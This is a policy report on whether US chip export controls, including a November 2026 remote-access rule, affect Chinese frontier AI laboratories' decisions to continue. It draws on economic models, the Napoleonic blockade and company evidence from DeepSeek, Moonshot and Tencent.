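# Do export controls and sanctions change whether frontier AI projects continue?

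## What do the controls restrict, and when has a project persisted?

Governments use export controls and sanctions to deny goods, services or money to foreign states, firms or people. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit the computing power ("compute") that organisations in China and some other countries can obtain for artificial intelligence. The rules most affect frontier AI projects, which try to train general-purpose models at or near the best capability of the day, because such training uses many thousands of specialised chips at once. Most of the debate over the policy is about how much it slows these projects. Whether it affects the decision to continue them is a separate question, because a laboratory can be slowed for years without anyone there considering stopping.

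An export control requires anyone sending a listed item to a given destination, user or use to obtain a licence first. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the list and decides licence applications. Applicants should expect refusal under a review policy of "presumption of denial", while officials start without that assumption under "case-by-case review". A sanction targets a state, firm or person, and can block assets, forbid lending or ban trade altogether. A Chinese laboratory subject only to chip controls can still borrow, hire, sell its products and buy anything not on the list. The Commerce Department's Entity List names particular organisations, as a sanction does, but restricts them as an export control does, by requiring a licence to send them American technology.

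A government can restrict an AI project's access to chipmaking equipment, chips, remote computing, finished models and finance. *Beyond Chips*, a policy paper from American Action Forum, attributes 89 per cent of the value added in the chipmaking equipment industry to the United States, Europe and Japan. Washington has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict China's access to that equipment. For chips, the same paper attributes 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025 to American firms, chiefly Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A project without its own chips can rent remote access to someone else's. The newest restrictions are on finished models, and in June 2026 the Trump administration limited foreign access to two models from the American laboratory Anthropic. Governments usually restrict finance through sanctions or investment bans.

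These restrictions take effect at different speeds. A ban on chipmaking tools reduces a factory's chip output years later. A laboratory keeps the chips it already has after a ban on chips, but a cloud provider can end its remote access to chips within weeks.

### The American chip rules, 2022 to early 2026

The current series of rules began on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, chipmaking equipment and certain uses in supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip limits combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the gaps that followed: fixed technical criteria that allowed simple workarounds, products that fell just under the thresholds,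 and smuggling. Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, was one of the products just under the thresholds.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of link speed and relied on "total processing performance", or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, counting each multiply-and-add as two, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that a buyer cannot avoid the rule by assembling many small chips. *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how these measures determine whether a chip needs a regular licence, is eligible for an exception or is free of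 control. The 2023 revision also required a licence for chips going to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The meaning of "for an entity" came into dispute in 2026.

The next large package, in December 2024, went further up the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment. It also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List at the same time, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

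Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. The rule divided countries into tiers and gave those in the middle tier quotas of computing power. It also covered the weights (trained parameters) of certain models. Applications to send these weights to firms from outside the top tier faced a presumption of denial, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it eighteen months later.

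The US government reversed its policy on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit under the 2023 limits, within a year. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government now required a licence to export it. In July the company said officials had assured it of licences, and in August President Trump confirmed an arrangement for the government to take 15 per cent of the revenue.

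On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau, including Nvidia's stronger H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive for domestic use, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that the cap would allow almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. However, an American licence has not guaranteed delivery, because Beijing has restricted H200 imports. Financial Express (2026) reported that on 17 November 2026 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China, after selling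 $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These rules governed where a chip could go but left unclear who could use it remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the rankings of chip importers as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The bureau had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider sent the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that position with the new one.

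The bureau filed an interim final rule on the subject on 16 November 2026. Such a rule binds at once while the public may still comment, and this one took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop firms from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the term that the administration now uses for AI.)

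Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of access to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The embargoed group has 22 members, including Russia, Iran and North Korea (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026). A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is included.

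The new limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s or, according to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The same article notes that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The new limit is low for a frontier project. In ninety days at 40 per cent of their peak rate, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the 10²⁵ at which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A Chinese tenant can still rent enough computing power below the limit to train a modest model or serve a limited number of users.

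The rule adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network. On its face, it does not add up what one tenant rents from several unconnected providers, but a single training run is hard to divide that way, and the bureau can impose a licence requirement on a particular supplier by letter. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also necessary when someone else rents the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. Suppliers must obtain the data centre's checks on who owns its customers, and if the centre does not provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to have known of the forbidden use. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the supplier reports it. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United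 States, because chips installed there have not left the country.

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies at this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The duty covers chips already installed. National Law Review (2026) stresses that a later change in who uses the capacity can require authorisation even if the original import did not. WilmerHale finds the 90-day provision unclear because the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

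The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because the bureau sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as subject to the rule's licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved entities; the other law firms' summaries name only the five.

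Accounts as late as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's, of 3 December 2026, describe the rule in its November form, but the comment period runs into January 2027 and the rule may not last in that form. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that the House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give the bureau authority over cloud access. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts whether the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule without it. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

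The bureau now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company using more than half of the computing power. On that reading, much of the rental business had been unlawful for three years. But a restriction affects a laboratory's plans only through what the laboratory and its suppliers believe is allowed, and many of them evidently believed that renting was. November 2026 is therefore the better starting date for the restriction when studying decisions, even if a court were to accept the bureau's interpretation.

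### Four outcomes for a restricted project

In this report, a project has "persisted" if it continues towards its original aim after a restriction, even if it becomes smaller or slower. For example, a laboratory that trains a model two years late on a third of the chips it wanted has still persisted. The table distinguishes the possibilities and gives the evidence for each.

| Outcome | Evidence that marks it | What can mislead |
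|---|---|---|
| Continues at planned scale | Spending and training runs match plans made before the restriction; releases keep their usual interval | Stockpiled chips can hide a shortage for a year or more |
| Continues at a smaller scale or slower pace | Smaller training runs, late releases, rationed access for users, unfilled chip orders | Better algorithms also reduce the chips a run needs |
| Changes direction | The laboratory stops training its own frontier models and builds products on other firms' models, or moves its staff to another field | A switch of chip supplier leaves the aim unchanged |
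| Is abandoned | Closure, dismissal of the team, cancelled data centres, assets written off | Silence may mean secrecy |

A project in either of the first two rows has persisted. The hardest distinction is between slowing down and changing direction. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones to train the same kind of model counts as continuing, because its aim is the same. A company that gives up training to sell applications has changed direction, even if its revenue grows.

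The measure of "planned scale" must predate the restriction. Otherwise, a laboratory that quietly halves its plans and then meets them will seem unaffected. Spending can also mislead, because a restriction can raise the price of each unit of computing power, through middlemen or less efficient domestic chips, so a budget can grow while the project shrinks. Training runs and the number of working chips are better measures when that information is published.

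Company statements are weaker evidence than any of these. CNAS observes that Chinese AI companies name the chip shortage as the critical bottleneck to their progress. That is good reason to think the controls affect the pace of their work, but a laboratory that complains of a bottleneck is usually still trying to get past it. Companies also have an interest in what they say, since claiming a shortage may help them win subsidies and appearing confident may attract investors.

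### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Sorting projects into these outcomes shows what happened to them after a restriction. Whether the restriction caused the outcome depends on what the same project would have done without it, which nobody can observe. A laboratory that closes in 2024 may have lacked chips or customers, and one that does well might have done better without the restriction.

The usual way to isolate the effect of the controls is a comparison, but each available comparison has a flaw. Comparing a Chinese laboratory's record before and after October 2022 mixes the effect of the controls with that of everything else that changed, especially the worldwide surge of investment in AI after the release of ChatGPT that November. Chinese and American laboratories differ in their capital markets, customers and governments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect either. No group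 of Chinese laboratories was exempt from the chip rules and could serve as a control group. Additions to the Entity List come closer to providing one because they apply to particular firms from particular dates, but the firms left off the list face the same chip rules.

The controls also changed over time. Morrison Foerster describes their expansion as coming "in fits and starts", and in about three months the H20 went from being sold without a licence, to needing one, to being promised one. American licence conditions, Chinese import limits and Nvidia's own commercial judgement all affected the shipments that Nvidia halted in November 2026, and without an explanation from the company there is no sound way to tell how much each contributed. If a Chinese laboratory runs short of H200s in 2027, either government's policy could be the cause.

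The selection effect would remain a problem even with good data on every restricted project. Governments restrict the projects that worry them, which tend to be large, capable ones with determined sponsors, and these are the most likely to continue regardless of restrictions. The remote-access rule's threshold builds in this selection by exempting small tenants and covering large ones.

Comparing restricted with unrestricted projects can mislead if governments restrict the projects most likely to continue. Suppose, hypothetically, that a restriction lowers any project's chance of continuing by 10 percentage points. Without restrictions, 95 per cent of projects with determined sponsors would continue, as would 60 per cent of those with lukewarm sponsors. If the government restricts only the determined group, 85 per cent of restricted projects continue, against 60 per cent of unrestricted ones.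 The restriction then appears to raise persistence by 25 points, even though it lowered the restricted projects' chance of continuing by 10.

Projects that never began distort the record further. Suppose ten sponsors consider building a frontier model, and four drop the idea because they expect to lose their chip supply. The other six start projects and face the restriction, and five of them continue. The visible record shows that five of six projects, or 83 per cent, persisted. But only half of the ten sponsors continued, and most of the restriction's effect came before there was a project to observe. Feasibility studies, withdrawn tenders or funding requests sometimes preserve evidence of such decisions, but an idea dropped in conversation leaves none. Fear of restrictions can also lead a government to start a project it would otherwise have left to others, because it expects to lose access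 to foreign technology.

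## How can a restriction change the decision to continue?

Whoever pays for a frontier AI project has to decide from time to time whether the remaining work is worth its price. A simple rule is to carry on if

p(V + R) > C

where p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is its commercial value if it does, R is its strategic value (what success is worth to the sponsor for security, independence or rivalry) and C is the cost to complete. A restriction can change all four. A shortage of chips lowers the chance of success, middlemen and inefficient substitutes raise the cost, and losing foreign customers lowers the commercial value. Strategic value can move either way, and much of the argument over whether controls discourage rivals or provoke them is about this term.

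Past spending has no term of its own and matters only because it may have reduced what is left to pay. Suppose a project costs 60 in total and has an even chance of producing something worth 80. Nobody should start it, because the expected value is only 40, but a sponsor who has already spent 30 should finish it, because only 30 remains to be paid. That sponsor is not making the mistake that sunk-cost experiments test for. The purchase price of chips a laboratory already owns is also past spending, but the laboratory could sell the chips or rent them out, so C includes the income it gives up by keeping them. A chip ban raises that income, which makes continuing more expensive even for a laboratory with a full stockpile.

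The figures in this table are illustrative, in any unit of money.

| Case | p | V | R | C | p(V + R) − C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | Continue |
| Restriction lowers p and raises C | 0.45 | 60 | 20 | 42 | −6 | Stop |
| Same restriction, but R also rises | 0.45 | 60 | 45 | 42 | 5.25 | Continue |
| Same restriction, but the state pays 10 of the cost | 0.45 | 60 | 20 | 32 | 4 | Continue |

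With the restriction in place, the project breaks even when R reaches about 33. The last row shows the subsidy in the laboratory's accounts, but the state also needs a reason to pay it. If the restriction has made success worth 25 more to the state, as in the third row, a 45 per cent chance of success is worth an extra 11.25 to it, so a subsidy of 10 is worth paying. The last two rows may then describe the same motive, first as a value to the state and then as a payment to the laboratory, and adding them together would count it twice.

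The rule assumes that a project either succeeds completely or produces nothing of value. In practice, a failed project can leave behind trained engineers and useful software, and a sponsor who mainly wants those will accept a very low chance of success.

### Shrinking the project, or waiting

A laboratory can also make the project smaller. Suppose a half-size version costs half as much, 15 before the restriction and 21 after it. It has the same chance of success as the full version and half the commercial value, but it keeps 18 of the 20 in strategic value because a decent domestic model serves the state nearly as well as a leading one. Without the restriction, the small version is worth 9 and the full one 10, so the laboratory prefers the full one. With the restriction, the full version is worth -6 and the small one 0.6, so the laboratory halves the project and continues.

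Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a real case of the same kind. The controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, but the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek still released a high-performing model for far less than its American competitors spent. The article credits better memory management and synthetic data (computer-generated training material). Such engineering brings C back down. We don't know what DeepSeek would have built with more chips, so the release is better evidence about whether projects continue than about how large they would otherwise be.

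When the rules keep changing, a laboratory may also do better to wait before committing. In the standard theory, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed in the 1990s, the freedom to decide later has value if an investor cannot recover money once spent and expects to learn something important soon. Committing now gives up that value. Suppose the laboratory in the table expects a ruling within a year that is equally likely to leave the project worth 10 or to make it worth −6. Committing today is worth 2 on average, so under the simple rule the laboratory would go ahead. Waiting, and going ahead only if the ruling is favourable, gives an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth 5 on average. The laboratory should therefore wait unless the delay itself costs more than 3.

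The same reasoning can justify continuing an existing project at a loss. A laboratory that dismisses its researchers may be unable to rehire them when the rules are relaxed. If keeping the team together for a year costs 3 and there is an even chance that the project will then be worth 10, the laboratory should keep the team, even if it achieves nothing that year. An outsider could think the laboratory is being stubborn or, if it publishes nothing, that it has abandoned the project.

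Some evidence suggests that uncertain rules hold back investment. *Tradeable Import Certificates* (2025) cites work by Handley and Limão on trade between China and the United States, in which uncertainty over trade policy deterred investment and kept exporters out of the market. But that work concerns sales abroad, while chip rules restrict what a laboratory can buy. A buyer who expects the rules to tighten has good reason to stockpile chips before they do. The reversals over Nvidia's H20 in 2025 also created uncertainty for Chinese laboratories, which could not plan around the chip, and for Chinese chip designers, which could not be sure that Nvidia would stay out of their market.

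### Why strategic value might rise

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains power over its trading partners when it can interrupt trade they would struggle to replace. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the idea to global networks such as finance and communications. These networks tend to concentrate in a few central nodes, and a state with authority over a node can use it to collect information or deny rivals access. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

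States that depend on a chokepoint someone else controls can also see their vulnerability. In *Introducing a New Paper on Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell observed that China and Russia were starting to think more systematically about how to stop others from coercing them. They have several ways to reduce a chokepoint's power, because it depends on more than market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also lists switching costs, inventories, and the time it takes to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. It predicts that a restriction will be costly at first and will, over time, encourage stockpiling, substitution, subsidies and parallel supply chains.

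In the continuation rule, a state that fears further denial values a home project as insurance. Suppose the state would lose 200 if a foreign supplier cut it off and it had no alternative at home. If it puts the chance of a cutoff at 10 per cent, a successful home project is worth 20 as insurance. If a new restriction raises its estimate to 22.5 per cent, the project is worth 45. These are the two values of R in the table.

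This mechanism works only if the restriction is unexpected. A government that already expected to lose its supply learns little from one more rule, so the first serious denial probably raises R more than the fifth does. The project must also protect against the specific loss that the restriction threatens. A Chinese model trained on Nvidia chips protects its users if Washington withdraws American models, but not if it bans chip sales. Chip controls may therefore raise the strategic value of a chip programme more than that of an AI laboratory.

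A country that builds its own AI as insurance against restrictions doesn't have to match the best product available. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggested that countries in the middle tier of the abandoned Diffusion Rule might together build a "functional, mid-tier AI stack" (chips, data centres and models) to gain some autonomy from Washington. This was speculation, but if it is right, a restriction could lead to more national AI projects without adding any at the frontier.

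### Protection and the Napoleonic blockade

A restriction also protects producers in the target country from a foreign competitor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists stronger incentives for domestic compute producers as a drawback of chip controls. This protection raises V, because a chipmaker that no longer competes with Nvidia can sell more. It also raises R if the state values having an industry that could later manage on its own. The same protection hurts a laboratory that must now buy worse or more expensive chips at home.

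Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, measured the effect of protection on mechanised cotton spinning in Napoleonic France. Britain had invented the technology, and France was slow to adopt it. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies and Britain had 18,000. In 1806 Napoleon banned British goods from the Continent. Smugglers evaded the ban, but they had to take indirect routes, mainly through southern Europe. British yarn became much harder to get in northern France, while little changed in the south. Some regions therefore received far more protection than others for reasons unrelated to cotton, a kind of comparison that the American chip rules do not offer.

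Juhász reconstructed the routes from ship movements reported in *Lloyd's List*, a shipping newspaper. She calculated each French department's shortest distance to London, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 of a kilometre by land, and found that the average rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres by land to 1,055. She then compared the number of mechanical spindles per thousand inhabitants in 1803 and 1812 across 88 departments, using a regression that removes permanent differences between departments and changes common to all of them. The regression predicts that a department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance gained more spinning capacity than one at the 25th, by an amount about equal to the average department's total in 1812. She found no such effect for wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain and whose technology was not changing.

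The advantage outlasted the wars. Each extra spindle that protection had produced by 1812 led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The published version of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) also reports higher industrial value added per person in these regions up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

The number of spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million between 1803 and 1812. The regression cannot show how much of that growth the blockade caused, because it compares regions and leaves out any growth they shared. Some of the north's gain may have displaced spinning in the south, which declined near the Spanish border, where officials reported bankruptcies. France and Britain also put up trade barriers after the wars, so French spinners never had to compete on fully open terms, although their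 exports did grow.

Napoleon's blockade kept out a rival's finished product. Britain's own ban on exporting spinning machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers is a closer match to an export control. It lasted until 1843, and Juhász treats it as a barrier to French adoption. American controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China shelter Chinese chip designers, much as the blockade sheltered the northern French spinners, while the controls on chipmaking equipment resemble the British machinery ban. The French got around that ban with blueprints, spies and recruited British engineers, and the original jenny cost only about seven times a spinner's weekly wage, but advanced chipmaking machines are far harder to copy.

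Juhász is cautious about applying the result today. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), she says that infant-industry arguments really work only for countries behind the technological frontier, and that multinational firms can now move technology and people much more easily than in Napoleon's time. China's chip industry is behind the frontier, so it meets her first condition. Her second caution applies less here because export controls are meant to stop that movement.

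### Why strategic value might fall

If a project's strategic value lies mostly in finishing first, a restriction that puts it further behind can destroy that value. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

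Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and takes precautions s. The second team must cut its own precautions to just below s − Δ to win, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can take precautions up to that level without giving the second team a reason to compete. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.8. If a restriction widens the lead to 0.6, the leader can take full precautions (s = 1), because the second team could then win only with precautions below 0.4 and does better by accepting the 0.5 it gets from the leader's success.

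That result assumes the restriction leaves enmity unchanged. If enmity rises to 0.8 as the lead widens to 0.6, the limit falls to 0.75, and the second team is slightly more willing to compete than it was before the restriction. The teams in this model also can't quit. They choose only how careful to be, and the model leaves out the expense of competing, so we can only infer from it that a distant follower would give up.

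*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches almost the opposite result. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, which is slower but safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. With a winner-takes-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, a state at parity will match its rival's pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 0.76 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state that is 0.4 behind, the threshold is about 2.1. If its rival pauses, that state has a 12 per cent chance of winning by pausing too and a 22 per cent chance by racing, and its racing adds to the danger only if it wins.

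This model has no development costs either. Adding them brings back the possibility that a severe setback makes a follower quit, though a moderate one can still make it reckless. By the paper's formulas, racing against a paused leader raises a state's chance of winning by 18 percentage points at parity, by 10 points when it is 0.4 behind, and by less than 1 point when it is 1.0 behind. A state that is 1.0 behind would therefore stop if racing cost even 1 per cent of the prize.

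Restrictions can also change the leader's incentives. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing brings less benefit when opponents are not racing or would probably lose. Controls that work should therefore give American laboratories less reason to hurry.

How far this applies depends on what second place is worth. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads in AI do not last, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A company that is a few months behind can still sell its model, and a state can still use it. Roussel and colleagues report that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, allows for such earnings during the race. Including these earnings weakens the case for dropping out.

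Models built specifically for chip controls also disagree. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses models in which the United States moves first and China responds, and concludes that Washington can force China into damaging trade-offs. In Park's *A Model of the Chip War* (2021), a sanction on a chokepoint draws less productive firms into the market, and it backfires unless nearly all existing and new suppliers cooperate. This result depends on new suppliers being able to enter. If nobody can make a usable substitute for ten years, the restriction mostly raises costs during that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict speed up the rival's own innovation and controls that are too lax let the rival evade them. So whether a restriction encourages or discourages continuing depends on magnitudes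 that theory doesn't supply. In the worked example, the project continues if R rises from 20 to 34 but stops if R rises only to 32.

### Beliefs about superintelligence

An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says the case for strict chip controls rests on expecting transformative AI within two or three years. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) reports a similar argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They would tighten the controls if progress is accelerating towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. The Brookings commentary judged in February 2026 that progress had levelled off. Later results that year contradict this, but its point that the right policy depends on the forecast still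 holds.

The same forecast affects the restricted sponsor's decision. If the sponsor expects progress to level off, V comes from selling useful products at a good price, and R comes from not depending on foreigners. Neither requires being first, so a delay of a year or two does limited damage. In the worked example, the restricted project continues only if V and R together exceed about 93.

If a sponsor expects superintelligence soon and expects the winner to take everything, its decision to continue depends on its chance of coming first. Suppose the restriction has cut that chance to 5 per cent. At a cost of 42, the project is worth continuing only if the prize exceeds 840. Few companies could justify that to their investors. A government that believes the prize is lasting military superiority might value it at more than 840 and fund the project. The same expectation about the race can therefore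 lead a company to close its laboratory and a government to start its own programme.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, as such a government believes, a race towards it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. Success could then do the sponsor great harm, so R should be lower than the size of the prize suggests. A sponsor that accepts this has a reason to stop or negotiate, provided it trusts its rival to do the same. A restriction justified as a way to win the race makes that trust harder to build.

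## Did China's frontier AI laboratories cut back after the chip controls?

Outsiders don't know what values a laboratory's managers would assign to each term of the continuation rule, but the managers' decisions are easier to see from the models they release, the chips they use, the money they spend and what they tell investors. Most of the Chinese evidence concerns six companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) specialise in AI models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are large internet companies that can fund AI with income from their other businesses.

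None of the six laboratories is known to have stopped training its own models because of the controls, so by the definition used here they have all persisted, some at a slower pace. Chip shortages have limited how many customers some of them could serve, and in November 2026 Tencent expected its next model to take longer.

### New models and waiting lists

DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800s, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). It released V3 in December 2024 and V4 sixteen months later, in April 2026. That is a long interval in this field, although DeepSeek updated V3 in between. In 2025, Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* repeated a report that the company had delayed a launch to avoid giving users slow service.

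Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 a year later, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). Both attracted more users than the company could serve. Days after launching K2, Moonshot publicly admitted that the model was very slow, and K3's popularity led to a waiting list for subscriptions, as Tom's Hardware reported. Zhipu had similar trouble after releasing GLM 4.7 in December 2025, and capped new sign-ups for its coding product at 20 per cent of the previous daily number, according to an Asia Society analysis.

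A laboratory can fit a training run to the chips it has by training for longer or making the model smaller, but it has much less control over how many people want to use the model. Tencent openly put its own work first, and in 2025 it kept AI chips that it could have rented to cloud customers. In the continuation rule, a shortage of chips for serving users lowers a project's commercial value (V) more than its chance of success (p). But American laboratories also ration popular products, so a waiting list alone doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage.

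Publishing a model's weights eases the problem, because a cloud company with plenty of Nvidia chips can then serve users the laboratory cannot. Mint's article gives this as one reason why Chinese laboratories publish so many models. Other providers began serving K3 as soon as Moonshot released its weights, but they collect revenue that Moonshot might have earned.

Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024 and has continued to update Qwen since, although it now keeps the weights of its best models private. ByteDance is privately held and publishes less about its spending, so its hardware is better evidence. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation after Hopper,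 which includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. A cluster of that size suggests that ByteDance is not winding down its AI work.

### Tencent's spending

Tencent is the best candidate for a company that spent less because it could not buy chips. In the table, the figure for the third quarter of 2025 comes from Tencent (2025) and the others come from The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is the first-half total minus the second-quarter figure.

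| Period | Capital spending, billion yuan |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 13.0 |
| All of 2025 | about 79 |
| January to March 2026 | 31.9 |
| April to June 2026 | 52.8 |
| July to September 2026 | 81.4 |

The 13 billion yuan that Tencent spent in autumn 2025 was 24 per cent less than a year earlier. Tencent gave no reason in its results, but it said that year that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business, so a lack of chips is a plausible cause. Tencent may also have needed to buy less in autumn because it had stocked up earlier. Its operating capital spending rose almost 300 per cent to 26.4 billion yuan in the first quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, also told analysts in May that the company would probably spend more time on software "rather than just force buying GPUs", as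 Sun (2025) reported. Even if a lack of chips were the whole explanation, the United States and China would share responsibility, because China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 that year after the United States had allowed sales again.

The fall did not last. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending was more than six times what it had been a year earlier and well above analysts' forecast of 55.4 billion yuan, as reported in World Journal's *AI建設大增 騰訊自由現金流擴至負691億人民幣*. UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model* gives a lower spending figure of 65.1 billion yuan, which would still be five times as much as a year earlier. Tencent also paid in advance for computing power. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan but would have been positive 16.9 billion without these prepayments,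 which implies that they came to about 86 billion yuan.

That quarter ended before the remote-access rule of November 2026, so it shows what Tencent was willing to spend while it could still rent advanced chips abroad. The company's forecast is more useful because it came two days after the bureau filed the rule. HK01's *騰訊料AI算力受限礙模型研發* reports that Tencent expected capital spending to stay near its peak for the rest of 2026 and through 2027, and to decline gradually from 2028. The restriction had not led Tencent to announce a smaller budget, although the same budget may now buy fewer or worse chips.

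On the same call, Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. He said all Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started renting or building data centres abroad, and he expected Tencent's next model to take longer in the near term. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, did not expect cloud revenue to suffer much, because that business mainly runs finished models and Tencent's newer ones could run on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. Both men had reason to reassure shareholders, so Lau's admission of a delay deserves more weight than his prediction that the rule would help China's own chip industry.

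### Where the computing power came from

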